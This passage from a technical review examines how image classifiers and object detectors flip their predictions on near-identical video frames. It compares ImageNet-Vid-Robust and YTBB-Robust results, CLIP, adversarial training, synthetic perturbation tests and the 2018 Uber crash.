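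Shankar and colleagues attribute Gu and colleagues' smaller loss mainly to a less stringent metric. They are probably right, but the videos matter too. On YTBB-Robust, whose anchors come from Gu and colleagues' set, the median drop was only 10 points. The closest match to Gu and colleagues' networks is a ResNet-152 that Shankar and colleagues trained further on the same training anchors. Its accuracy fell from 92.9% on anchors to 84.7% on pm-10, a drop of 8.2 points. So the metric has to account for the difference between 3 and about 8 points, and the remaining difference, up to 16, reflects different videos and different training.

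An average loss of 3% can easily accompany a drop of 8.2 points from 92.9%. The drop means that about 9% of the correctly classified anchors have at least one similar frame that the network gets wrong. YTBB-Robust has about 18 similar frames per anchor, so an average loss of 3% would require about six wrong frames for each affected anchor (3% × 18 / 9%). That is plausible, since a dog that is hard to recognise in one frame will often be hard to recognise in the next few. The calculation combines a rough figure from one study with a network from the other, so it shows only that the results are compatible.

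The lack of human review in Gu and colleagues' study can't explain their smaller figure, since dissimilar pairs should make the loss larger.

### What 84.8% and 70.2% mean for one network

The ResNet-152 trained further on ImageNet-Vid classified about 940 of the 1,109 anchors in ImageNet-Vid-Robust correctly (84.8%), and it classified every similar frame correctly for about 778 (70.2%). Even if all 778 were among the 940, this leaves about 162 anchors that the network classified correctly while misclassifying at least one similar frame, at most about a third of a second away. These are about 17% of the anchors it classified correctly.

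The 17% figure is a minimum. In the published formula, *S*ₖ(*aᵢ*) contains the frames that reviewers compared with the anchor, but it is unclear whether it also includes the anchor itself. If it doesn't, the network could pass a group despite misclassifying the anchor. Any such group would count toward the 778 but not the 940, so more than 162 of the correctly classified anchors would have a misclassified neighbour.

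The pm-10 accuracy of 70.2% shows that the network's errors are strongly clustered by video. If the network had an 84.8% chance of being right on each frame, independently of the others, it would be right on all 20 frames about 4% of the time (0.848²⁰). If it were always right or always wrong throughout a group, its pm-10 accuracy would be 84.8%, the same as on anchors. The actual figure is much closer to the second. Most clips are easy from beginning to end, some are hard throughout, and the accuracy drop comes from a sizeable minority that the network gets right on some frames and wrong on others.

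The two accuracies don't show how long the failures last. The 940 correctly classified anchors have about 17,900 similar frames around them. If each of the 162 affected anchors had a single wrong frame, the network would be wrong on less than 1% of these frames. If all the frames around those anchors were wrong, it would be wrong on 17%. This difference matters to anyone building a system around the network, because averaging over a few frames can remove a brief error but not a lasting one. Conditional accuracy complements these scores because it is averaged over the whole window and would distinguish the two cases.

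### Objections to the worst-case score

pm-k accuracy can only fall or stay the same as *k* grows, because the larger window contains every frame of the smaller one. Suppose a model gets each frame wrong with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. It will be right on all of 10 frames 90% of the time, on all of 20 frames 82% of the time and on all of 40 frames 67% of the time. Any imperfect model will look bad if the window is long enough, and the frame rate matters as well, since a camera that records twice as many frames per second gives the model twice as many chances to fail in the same third of a second.

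For this reason, pm-k scores are comparable only if *k*, the frame rate and the number of accepted frames are similar. But the dependence on *k* is not a flaw in itself. If an emergency brake acts on every frame, a single error can cause harm, so its maker needs to know the chance of at least one error. For a program that sorts holiday videos by animal, the average over frames is more relevant.

The accuracy drop is also one-sided. If a model gets the anchor wrong and all its neighbours right, its answer has changed, but this does not add to the drop. If the anchor is not part of its own set, this case makes the drop smaller, because the model gets credit under pm-k accuracy but none on the anchor. For single pairs this matters little, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right are about equally common, so doubling the count of one gives roughly the total. Doubling does not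 work for whole groups, because the model has to be right on every frame to pass but needs only one error to fail. A flip rate is better for counting changes in both directions.

One objection to pm-10 accuracy is that each model is scored on its own worst frames. The test selects these frames based on the model's answers, much as an attacker would, so two models with the same score may have failed on entirely different images. To check how much this matters, Shankar and colleagues also scored all the models on a fixed set of frames, using the similar frame that the most models got wrong for each anchor. The accuracy drop was smaller but still substantial.

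The drop on the shared frame cannot be larger than the drop under pm-k accuracy. A model that gets the shared frame wrong also fails the group under pm-k accuracy, but a model can fail the group on another frame and still get the shared one right. The definitions do not guarantee that a substantial drop remains. If each model failed on different frames, only a few models would get the most-missed frame near an anchor wrong. The remaining drop therefore suggests that models tend to fail on the same frames, and that choosing a different frame for each model does not fully explain the drop under pm-k accuracy.

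The control is weaker because it tests the same models whose errors were used to select the frames, so the selection still favours frames that are hard for these particular models. Testing a model that was not used in the selection would show whether the frames are hard for other models too, as testing DenseNet-121 did for ImageNet-A. The shared frames may also be harder for people, which would make the errors weaker evidence against the models.

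The accuracy drop is a poor way to compare models with different accuracies. In the 2019 tests, AlexNet fell from 49.0% on anchors to 32.2% on pm-10. That 16.8-point drop is only about two points more than the ResNet-152's 14.6, but AlexNet lost at least 34% of the anchors it had classified correctly, twice the ResNet-152's share. A model that classifies only 10% of the anchors correctly can't drop by more than 10 points, however inconsistent its predictions are.

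Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, deal with this by comparing each model with others of similar accuracy. They fit a curve to the results of 78 networks trained in the standard way on ImageNet. For any anchor accuracy *a*, the curve gives the pm-10 accuracy β(*a*) that such a network would be expected to have. The "effective robustness" of a model *f* is the distance from the curve:

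ρ(*f*) = pm-10 accuracy of *f* − β(anchor accuracy of *f*).

If standard networks that score 80% on anchors typically score 65% on pm-10, a network that scores 80% on anchors and 70% on pm-10 has an effective robustness of +5 points. A network with an effective robustness of zero can still be unsteady, but no more or less than its accuracy would suggest.

A training method can also improve ρ while lowering accuracy on both anchors and pm-10. Taori and colleagues therefore add "relative robustness" (τ), the pm-10 accuracy with the new method minus the pm-10 accuracy of the same network without it. Suppose the method lowers a network's accuracy from 80% to 60% on anchors and from 65% to 50% on pm-10, and the curve predicts 45% on pm-10 for a network with 60% on anchors. Then ρ is +5 points, but τ is −15. The new network does better on pm-10 than the curve predicts for its anchor accuracy, but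 it gets every similar frame right for fewer anchors than before.

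## How often classifiers and detectors fail on similar frames

In both video studies, the more accurate networks were also steadier, so it matters to compare networks of equal accuracy. The studies' results date from 2019 to 2021, and most of the networks tested are designs from the 2010s.

### More accurate networks are steadier

Gu and colleagues tested 12 network designs, from MobileNet, a small network intended for phones, to the much larger Inception-ResNet-V2. They trained each design twice on the YouTube anchors, once from scratch and once starting from a version already trained on ImageNet. Accuracy ranged from 72.5% to 80.4% for the networks trained from scratch, and from 83.9% to 88.7% for those pretrained on ImageNet. Even the least accurate pretrained network was more accurate than the best one trained from scratch.

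They trained their own networks because ordinary ImageNet networks lost 27% of accuracy on average when used directly on the YouTube frames. Those errors come from unfamiliar footage and labels, and would have made it harder to see the effect of small changes between frames.

For all 24 networks, conditional accuracy was highest on frames a fifteenth of a second from the anchor and fell as the gap grew to a third of a second. This decline is consistent with larger changes causing more errors, but nobody had reviewed these frames, so some of it may come from scenes that had visibly changed.

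Conditional accuracy was also higher for the more accurate networks, partly for arithmetic reasons. If neighbouring frames are as easy as anchors, a network with accuracy *a* misclassifies a share 1 − *a* of each, so it gets both frames right in at least a share 2*a* − 1 of pairs. Its conditional accuracy is therefore at least (2*a* − 1)/*a*, which is 62% for the weakest of the 24 networks and 87% for the strongest. The best networks scored about 97%, far above this minimum, so the arithmetic makes the relation likely but doesn't guarantee it.

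Shankar and colleagues found a similar relation with their stricter score. They tested 47 classifiers, including some trained on noisy pictures or hardened against attacks, and every one had clearly lower pm-10 accuracy than anchor accuracy. Plotting one accuracy against the other put the networks close to a straight line. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet fell from 67.5% to 52.5%, and the ResNet-152 trained further on video frames fell from 84.8% to 70.2%. The ResNet-152 is 17 points more accurate on anchors, but its drop is almost the same (14.6 points against 15.0).

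Gu and colleagues concluded that researchers should keep working on accuracy, while Shankar and colleagues concluded that better accuracy is not enough to remove the drop. Both conclusions fit the same data. The ResNet-50 lost at least 22% of the anchors it had classified correctly and the ResNet-152 at least 17%, so the more accurate network was steadier by that measure but still failed often.

In their abstract, Shankar and colleagues give median drops of 16 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 10 on YTBB-Robust. But in the full list of networks in their 2019 version, the medians are 17 points for the 45 networks on the first set and about 15 for the 60 on the second. The 10-point figure is closer to the results of the eight networks trained further on YouTube frames, most of which dropped by 8 to 12 points. For ordinary ImageNet networks, the two sets are therefore more alike than the abstract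 suggests. *Representation learning from videos in-the-wild* (2020) reports a larger drop on ImageNet-Vid-Robust than any on the 2019 list, for a network pre-trained on video whose accuracy fell from 57.9% to 36.5%.

The failures are spread across many classes. For the ResNet-152 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the median drop per class was 14.0 points, about the same as the drop on the whole set, although lions and monkeys were especially hard. On YTBB-Robust, the median drop per class was 6.7 points, somewhat less than the drop on the whole set, so a few bad classes account for more of the total there. The figures for single classes are rough because ImageNet-Vid-Robust has an average of 37 anchors per class and YTBB-Robust contains only four zebras.

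The straight line complicates the argument against the classifiers. If anchor accuracy predicts pm-10 accuracy well, then ordinary accuracy does measure steadiness to some extent, at least when ranking networks. No two networks on the 2019 list differ nearly as much as the imaginary classifiers A and B, which had the same accuracy although only B ever flipped. Two versions of a design called DPN score 74.0% and 73.7% on anchors, and 59.9% and 54.0% on pm-10. That six-point gap matters, but some of it may be chance. Accuracy alone still doesn't show how often a network fails on similar frames. One network scores 67.5% on single frames but gets every similar frame right for only 52.5% of the anchors.

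### What CLIP's smaller drop shows

CLIP seemed to break the pattern in the 2021 results. OpenAI trained the model to match pictures with text, using 400 million pairs from the internet. To classify a frame, CLIP compares it with a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a fox", and picks the closest match. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the classes. CLIP's accuracy fell from 95.3% to 89.2% on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and from 95.2% to 88.5% on YTBB-Robust. Shankar and colleagues describe it as significantly more robust than anything else they tested.

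CLIP failed on 11% of the groups of similar frames in ImageNet-Vid-Robust, compared with 30% for the ResNet-152, so it was clearly the better model to choose. But its anchor accuracy was also higher, and a model that makes few errors will fail on few groups. It is harder to establish whether CLIP is more consistent across similar frames than expected from its accuracy.

The answer depends on how the trend continues at accuracies above those of the other networks. A straight line fitted to the 45 networks on the 2019 list predicts a pm-10 accuracy of about 79% for a model with CLIP's anchor accuracy, and CLIP scores ten points higher. However, the trend can't stay linear up to 100% anchor accuracy. The anchor is a random frame, so a model that is right on every anchor should be right on nearly every neighbouring frame, and the drop from anchor to pm-10 accuracy has to shrink towards zero.

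Odds describe these drops better than percentages do. The odds of being right are the accuracy divided by the error rate, so a network with 80% accuracy has odds of 4:1. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, notes that accuracy on new test sets rises linearly with ImageNet accuracy when both are converted to the logarithm of the odds. A similar relationship holds between anchor accuracy and pm-10 accuracy. Requiring a network to be right on every similar frame cuts its odds roughly in half, and all 45 networks kept between 42% and 58% of their odds on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. CLIP kept 41%, as its odds fell from about 20:1 to about 8:1.

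The last column of this table gives the same figure for other networks. It is calculated from the published accuracies and doesn't appear in the papers.

| Test set | Network | Accuracy on anchors | pm-10 accuracy | Drop (points) | Odds kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 67.5% | 52.5% | 15.0 | 53% |
| | ResNet-152, trained further on video frames | 84.8% | 70.2% | 14.6 | 42% |
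| | Noisy Student | 88.0% | 82.1% | 5.9 | 63% |
| | CLIP, ImageNet classifier | 89.1% | 77.2% | 11.9 | 41% |
| | CLIP, zero-shot | 95.3% | 89.2% | 6.1 | 41% |
| YTBB-Robust | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 57.0% | 43.8% | 13.2 | 59% |
| | ResNet-152, trained further on video frames | 92.9% | 84.7% | 8.2 | 42% |
| | Noisy Student | 67.7% | 63.5% | 4.2 | 83% |
| | CLIP, ImageNet classifier | 68.7% | 63.1% | 5.6 | 78% |
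| | CLIP, zero-shot | 95.2% | 88.5% | 6.7 | 39% |

On this scale, CLIP is about as steady as its accuracy predicts. The 41% figure is imprecise because CLIP got only about 52 of the 1,109 anchors wrong, so a few more or fewer errors would change it noticeably. But the YTBB-Robust results support the same conclusion without extrapolation, because the ResNet-152 is almost as accurate there as CLIP. CLIP's anchor accuracy is 2.3 points higher and its drop is 1.5 points smaller, which is roughly what the higher accuracy predicts.

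The two CLIP rows for ImageNet-Vid-Robust use the same image encoder, the part of the model that turns a picture into a list of numbers. In one row, OpenAI's researchers fitted an ordinary classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet labels on top of the encoder, and the drop is 11.9 points. In the other, they used text descriptions of the test set's own classes, and the drop is 6.1 points. The encoder's output for a given frame is the same in both, so a steadier encoder can't explain the difference. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) found a similar gap in anchor accuracy on this set, with 95.9% for zero-shot CLIP and 86.5% after fine-tuning a linear classifier.

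Part of zero-shot CLIP's advantage comes from the class names. ImageNet has no label for an ordinary person, so a network limited to its labels is scored correct on a person in a YouTube frame only if it predicts "baseball player", "bridegroom" or "scuba diver". Zero-shot CLIP can predict "person". This helps explain why CLIP's accuracy on YouTube anchors is 95.2% with the set's own names and 68.7% with the ImageNet classifier. The missing labels also explain why the drop can be small for networks with low accuracy on YTBB-Robust. A network with no suitable label for an object is wrong in every frame, so these errors don't add to the drop.

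A shorter list of labels alone does not prevent a large drop, though. Shankar and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs using only the 30 ImageNet-Vid classes, and its accuracy still fell from 61.0% to 44.9%. Zero-shot CLIP's small drop therefore probably depends on both an encoder that represents the objects well and a list of classes that fits the test.

Noisy Student is better evidence that a network can be steadier without being more accurate. It learned partly from photographs labelled by an earlier network. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, its anchor accuracy was about a point lower than CLIP's with the ImageNet classifier, but it lost only half as many points. That difference in drops is probably too large to be chance. On YTBB-Robust the drops were much closer, at 4.2 and 5.6 points. The comparison also can't show which part of Noisy Student's design or training made it steadier.

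### Tests after 2021

The most recent test on both sets appears to be *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024), which compared six versions of CLIP with standard ImageNet networks. It averaged the anchor accuracy and the pm-10 accuracy into one number, which hides the drop between them. An average of 80% could come from 82% and 78%, or from 88% and 72%.

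Their results do show that CLIP's training doesn't help every design. With a ResNet-50 as its image encoder, CLIP averaged 64.9% on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, against 60.1% for the standard network. With the vision transformer ViT-B/16, which processes a picture as a grid of patches, CLIP scored 80.3% and the standard network 81.8%. Their best CLIP average on YTBB-Robust was only 64.1%, while the larger CLIP model in the table above averages about 92%. The main reason for the gap is probably that Wang and colleagues limited the models to ImageNet's labels, since the averages of their own six versions differ by at most eight points.

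They also suspect that CLIP does well on natural test images partly because it was trained on similar ones. When they removed test images resembling those in a public photo collection that overlaps with CLIP's training data, accuracy fell on ImageNetV2. OpenAI's researchers had similarly checked 35 datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2%, with almost no effect on overall accuracy. Neither result is conclusive for video. If CLIP had been trained on some of these clips, its accuracy would probably rise on both anchors and neighbouring frames, so the effect on the drop is hard to predict.

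There appears to be no test of a 2025 or 2026 image encoder on ImageNet-Vid-Robust or YTBB-Robust. Recent work addresses related problems instead. *VCR-Bench* (2026) tests 30 video classifiers against deliberate attacks, and *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) tests CLIP and DINOv2 on pictures edited by software, for example with JPEG compression. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) studies nine encoders, including DINOv2, as the camera moves around an object. Some of the views it finds unstable would also puzzle a person, such as a painting seen from an angle that hides what it shows.

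Researchers still regard the problem as unsolved. *Instant Video Models* (2025) calls flicker a significant problem for models that enhance images frame by frame, and lists object detection among other tasks where consistency over time is a concern. But the share of similar frames on which a current encoder's prediction changes is unknown. It could be much lower than in 2021, because image models have improved a lot since then. If the relation between accuracy and pm-10 still holds, better accuracy alone would have reduced it.

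### Why detectors lose the object as well as its name

A detector has to find an object as well as name it, so Shankar and colleagues tested three detectors on ImageNet-Vid-Robust to see which of the two they fail at on similar frames. They couldn't use YTBB-Robust because its annotators drew boxes on only one frame per second of video.

The reported mean average precision (mAP) depends on both the boxes and the score the detector gives each one. To compute the average precision for a class, one ranks its boxes from highest score to lowest and, at each box that finds another real object, records the share of boxes so far that are correct. The average of these shares is the average precision.

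Average precision depends on the order of the detector's scores as well as on its boxes. Suppose a frame contains one fox and the detector draws two boxes labelled "fox", one around the fox and one around a bush. If the fox's box has the higher score, average precision is 100%. If the bush's box scores slightly higher, average precision is 50%, because only one of the two top-scoring boxes is correct when the fox is found. A small change in the scores can therefore halve average precision even if neither box moves.

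For the localization results in the table, Shankar and colleagues ignored the names and checked only whether the boxes were in the right place.

| Detector | Task | mAP on anchors | mAP on worst similar frames | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Find and name | 62.8 | 48.8 | 14.0 |
| | Find only | 76.6 | 64.2 | 12.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | Find and name | 63.1 | 50.6 | 12.5 |
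| | Find only | 77.8 | 66.3 | 11.5 |
| R-FCN, ResNet-101 | Find and name | 79.4 | 63.7 | 15.7 |
| | Find only | 80.9 | 70.3 | 10.6 |

(R-FCN had different training data and a smaller set of test videos, so its scores are not directly comparable with the others.)

Most of the drop remains when detectors are scored only on where they place the box, so they are not merely confusing names, such as fox and sheep. Shankar and colleagues write that switching to localization does not improve the drop, but it does shrink a little for all three detectors, and by a third for R-FCN. In one of their examples, a detector both misnames a motorcycle and puts the box in the wrong place.

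They didn't test why this happens, but the detectors' design may explain it. In all three, one network computes features from the frame, and the detector uses them both to place boxes and to name their contents, so a small change in the picture that disturbs the features can affect both tasks. The scoring rule probably adds to the effect. Overlap is the area shared by the predicted and annotated boxes divided by the total area they cover. The minimum is 50%, so a box that overlaps the annotation by 52% in one frame and 48% in the next goes from correct to wrong, although a viewer would hardly notice the shift. Some of the localization errors may be harmless shifts like this.

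Training a network to locate objects doesn't seem to make it classify them much more consistently, either. Shankar and colleagues turned a Faster R-CNN into a classifier by taking the label of its most confident box. Its accuracy fell by about 12 points, compared with 15 for an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the same videos, but the difference is within the margin of error.

All three detectors are designs from 2015 and 2016, and their scores say little about the detectors in use today.

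### The Uber crash of 2018

Shankar and colleagues link flicker to a fatal crash on the evening of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs how the system classified her in the last seconds before the crash. Most of the labels came from lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses.

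| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
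| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's movement from its earlier positions and a typical goal for objects with the same label, so it expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along the lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as standing still. The sensors tracked the woman continuously for more than five seconds, but the software repeatedly discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways towards the car's lane.

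The system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid her within its braking limits. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in emergencies, so that a false alarm wouldn't cause a violent manoeuvre. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour just before it hit her.

The switches between "vehicle" and "other", several of them in about a second, may be flicker, but the published record doesn't include the lidar scans, so nobody can check from it whether the scans on either side of a switch were nearly identical. The car covered some 70 feet in that second, and the view changed a great deal over the whole five seconds. The system also combined lidar, radar and cameras, so its labels were not an image classifier's outputs for single video frames.

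The more important difference from a natural adversarial example is that the system never correctly labelled the woman a pedestrian, only a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Labelling her a vehicle throughout would have preserved her earlier positions, but it might not have saved her, because the software would still have predicted that she would follow the lane.

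Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. Fortune (2019) reported Uber's claim that the new version would have identified her correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Because Uber had also changed other parts of the system, this doesn't show how much discarding the positions contributed to the crash.

The crash is therefore good evidence that a change of label can have serious consequences when other software depends on it, but weak evidence about how often classifiers flip on similar frames. Flicker was at most one of several causes. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and listed Uber's poor safety practices among the contributing factors. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman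 or at least lessen the impact.

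## What synthetic attacks miss and what they catch

Premise 4 holds that tests with synthetic perturbations do not reveal the failures on video. Most robustness research relies on such tests, especially on attacks that may change every pixel of a photograph a little but none by much. The usual measure of the change is the ℓ∞ distance, the largest difference between two images at any single pixel value:

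*d*(*x*, *x*′) = maxᵢ |*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*|,

where *i* runs over all pixel values. The typical attack limit of 16 is a limit on this distance.

### Neighbouring frames lie far outside the attack limit

Gu and colleagues measured this distance for 10,000 pairs of video frames recorded 66 milliseconds apart. The mean was 213, with a standard deviation of 49, so in a typical pair at least one point changes by most of the range from black to white. Only 1.6% of the pairs were within the limit of 16. Of the pairs where the network was right on the anchor and wrong on its neighbour, less than 0.01% were within that limit.

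That last figure looks more precise than it can be. A network that errs on 3% of 10,000 pairs makes only 300 errors, so a single pair is already 0.3% of them. Gu and colleagues either pooled the errors of many networks or found no such pair. Either way, it is fair to say that almost none of the errors came from frames an attacker with the usual limit could have produced.

Nobody had checked these pairs by eye, so some of the large distances come from scenes that visibly changed, but those pairs can't explain the result. Reviewers rejected about one pair in five in the sets they checked. Even if a fifth of Gu and colleagues' pairs were visibly different and all of those had the maximum distance of 255, the others would still average about 200.

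Small pixel changes can still cause networks to make errors. Taori and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 in four ways, and its average accuracy fell from 76% to 21%. Two of these attacks limited the change at each pixel value to 0.5 and 2, far below 16. An attacker searches an enormous number of tiny changes for one that causes an error. The differences between video frames aren't selected this way, so they rarely cause errors when they are this small.

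### Why a harmless shift gives a large distance

Two frames can look the same even when the distance between them is 213. For example, a row of pixels across a sharp edge between black and white might have the values 0, 0, 0, 255, 255, 255. If the camera moves by one pixel, the row becomes 0, 0, 0, 0, 255, 255. The fourth value has changed by 255, the largest distance possible, but a viewer sees the same edge in what seems to be the same place.

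Edges in real video are softer. If an edge fades from black to white over five pixels, a one-pixel shift changes each value by about 50 out of 255. But an animal that crosses a 640-pixel-wide frame in eight seconds moves about five pixels in 66 milliseconds, enough to turn a black pixel white. One such pixel sets the ℓ∞ distance for the whole pair of frames, so the distance doesn't measure how much of the picture changed.

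Other ways of adding up the differences give different results. The table compares two changes to a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for these networks. The first moves a single vertical black-and-white edge by one pixel, and the second randomly raises or lowers each pixel's value by 16. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

| Measure | Edge moved by one pixel | Every pixel changed by 16 |
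|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 224 (0.4%) | 50,176 (100%) |
| ℓ∞ distance | 255 | 16 |
| ℓ2 distance | 3,817 | 3,584 |
| Average difference per pixel | 1.1 | 16 |

The moved edge is the larger change by a factor of 16 in ℓ∞ distance and the smaller one by a factor of 14 in average change per pixel, while the two are nearly equal in ℓ2 distance. The average seems to match what a viewer sees only because the picture has one edge. If the picture consisted of black and white stripes one pixel wide, the same shift would change every pixel by 255, but the stripes would look the same. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) argues that no single measure in this family accounts for human judgements of similarity, partly because they all weight every pixel equally.

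A pixel limit also allows some changes that people notice at once, such as noise on a clean, evenly coloured surface (*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023).

The limit has to stay small for the test to be meaningful, and a small limit excludes most real motion between video frames. With a limit of 128, an attacker could turn every photograph into the same flat grey, because no pixel value between 0 and 255 is more than 128 away from 128. A classifier can give that grey picture only one answer, so it could not be right about both a photograph of a fox and a photograph of an otter.

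Some researchers have therefore tried other kinds of attack. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), the attacker searches only over the picture's rotation angle and its horizontal and vertical shift. Shankar and colleagues took the idea for pm-k accuracy from this work, which scored networks on the worst of several such changes. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019) proposes combining several small changes, such as a pixel-limited perturbation followed by a slight shift, to cover more of the range of images that look alike to a person. Both approaches are still synthetic, but they include the kind of movement that occurs between video frames.

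### What hardened networks did on real frames

The distances show that pixel-limited attacks hardly ever produce anything like the video failures. Defences against these attacks may still help on video, because a network that has become insensitive to one kind of change may be less sensitive to others. Shankar and colleagues call it an open question whether even perfect robustness to such attacks would carry over to realistic changes.

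The standard defence is adversarial training. For each training picture, software computes the small change that most increases the network's error, and the network trains on the altered picture with the correct label. Shankar and colleagues tested a ResNeXt-101, a relative of ResNet, which was then the most robust network against ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet. The table compares it with ordinary ImageNet networks from their full list, some with similar accuracy and some with a similar design.

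| Test set | Network | Accuracy on anchors | pm-10 accuracy | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | ResNeXt-101, adversarially trained | 54.3% | 40.8% | 13.5 |
| | VGG-11 (similar accuracy) | 57.3% | 41.3% | 16.0 |
| | ResNeXt-101, ordinary | 73.3% | 57.2% | 16.1 |
| YTBB-Robust | ResNeXt-101, adversarially trained | 53.6% | 43.2% | 10.4 |
| | ResNet-18 (similar accuracy) | 54.4% | 38.1% | 16.3 |
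| | SE-ResNeXt-101, ordinary (similar design) | 59.2% | 45.2% | 14.0 |

(Shankar and colleagues' main table prints the first drop as 12.4, which does not match the two accuracies beside it. Their full list has 13.5.)

Shankar and colleagues describe the gain as modest, about 3% over models of similar accuracy, which fits the results on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. The advantage looks larger on YTBB-Robust, where the hardened network classified every similar frame correctly for about five percentage points more of the anchors than ResNet-18 did. But an ordinary network would still have been the better choice for video, since the ordinary ResNeXt-101 beat the hardened one by 16 points on pm-10 in ImageNet-Vid-Robust, although its drop was larger.

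A model trained without adversarial attacks also had a drop of this size at this accuracy. An old AlexNet that Shankar and colleagues fine-tuned on video frames fell from 57.3% to 43.6% on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, a drop of 13.7 points.

Training on noisy or blurred pictures did not reduce the drop in accuracy. Shankar and colleagues list seven ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet-Vid-Robust, each trained on pictures with one kind of damage, such as random noise, blur or JPEG compression. Their accuracy dropped by 15.0 to 18.7 points, compared with 15.0 for the ordinary ResNet-50. The only one that did as well as the ordinary network on this measure was trained on altered contrast, and it got just 38% of the anchors right.

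On YTBB-Robust, three networks trained on different kinds of noise were two to three points more accurate on anchors than a ResNet-50 with "regular" training, which appears to be the same training without the noise. Their pm-10 accuracy was higher by about the same amount, so the drops from anchor to pm-10 accuracy were almost equal (14.5 to 15.1 points, against 15.1 for the regular network). Noise training therefore seems to have helped with YouTube footage in general, which is often grainy, but not with changes between frames.

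Gu and colleagues also tried a defence called adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network to give similar scores to a picture and its attacked copy. It raised MobileNet's conditional accuracy by 0.8 points but did not help consistently across their 12 network designs.

### Synthetic tests that agree with video

Pixel-limited attacks are only one kind of synthetic test. Gu and colleagues asked whether any quick test could replace video when no suitable footage is available, and some of their results count against premise 4.

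They edited the anchor frames in ten ways, at five strengths each, and measured their 24 networks' conditional accuracy with the edited copies in place of neighbouring frames. They then calculated how strongly each result correlated with the networks' conditional accuracy on real neighbouring frames. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together in a straight line, 0 means they have no linear relation, and a negative value means one tends to fall as the other rises.

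Steadiness on video correlated 0.97 with steadiness under small shifts and 0.96 with steadiness under changes in colour saturation. The correlation was only 0.4 for JPEG compression and −0.1 for pixelation, which replaces the picture with coarse blocks. Gu and colleagues recommend shifts and colour changes as good proxies for steadiness on video.

The result for shifts makes sense, because much of the difference between neighbouring frames is movement, and small movements alter what a network samples from the picture. The result also depends on how the shift is made. Gu and colleagues moved the crop within a larger frame, so real scenery entered at one side as it left at the other, as when a camera turns. Azulay and Weiss instead moved a photograph within a larger image. Gu and colleagues object that this makes the test pictures unlike the training pictures. They suggest that this explains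 why Azulay and Weiss found modern networks less stable under shifts, while Gu and colleagues found the more accurate networks more stable.

Pretraining could also explain the high correlations. Only half of the 24 networks were pretrained on ImageNet. If pretraining makes a network better at recognising objects in general, the pretrained networks will do better on real neighbouring frames, shifted frames and oversaturated frames, and the three scores will correlate even if they have nothing else in common. A test that only tracks accuracy is of little use as a proxy, since accuracy is easier to measure.

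### The 204-network comparison

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions, including both video sets. To try to control for accuracy, they compared effective robustness, which is how far a network's pm-10 accuracy is from the value predicted by its anchor accuracy. On video, most defences against synthetic changes left networks close to the predicted value.

Adversarially trained networks were the main exception. Taori and colleagues found that they exceeded the prediction by an average of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. The versions built on ResNet-50 exceeded it by an average of 4.3 and 3.9 points, but their pm-10 accuracy was lower than the ordinary ResNet-50's, by 8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.7 on YTBB-Robust.

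If the ordinary ResNet-50 lies on the predicted curve, the single-frame accuracy lost to adversarial training should have lowered pm-10 accuracy on ImageNet-Vid-Robust by 12.8 points. The actual drop was 8.5 points, so steadier predictions recovered 4.3 points, about a third of the expected loss. On YTBB-Robust, the expected drop was 4.6 points and the actual drop was 0.7, so they recovered most of the loss. Adversarial training therefore makes predictions steadier on real video, but on average not enough to offset the errors it adds.

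Noisy Student was the only network with extra training data to combine high accuracy with substantial effective robustness (2.4 and 7.4 points). Taori and colleagues suggest studying its self-training further but did not separate the effect of self-training from the effects of the network's other features.

They also correlated effective robustness on video with effective robustness on each synthetic test. The results look almost like the reverse of Gu and colleagues' list.

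| Synthetic test | Gu and colleagues, video | Taori and colleagues, ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Taori and colleagues, YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small shifts | 0.97 | not tested | not tested |
| Saturation | 0.96 | 0.26 to 0.38 | 0.16 to 0.27 |
| Brightness | 0.93 | 0.22 to 0.29 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
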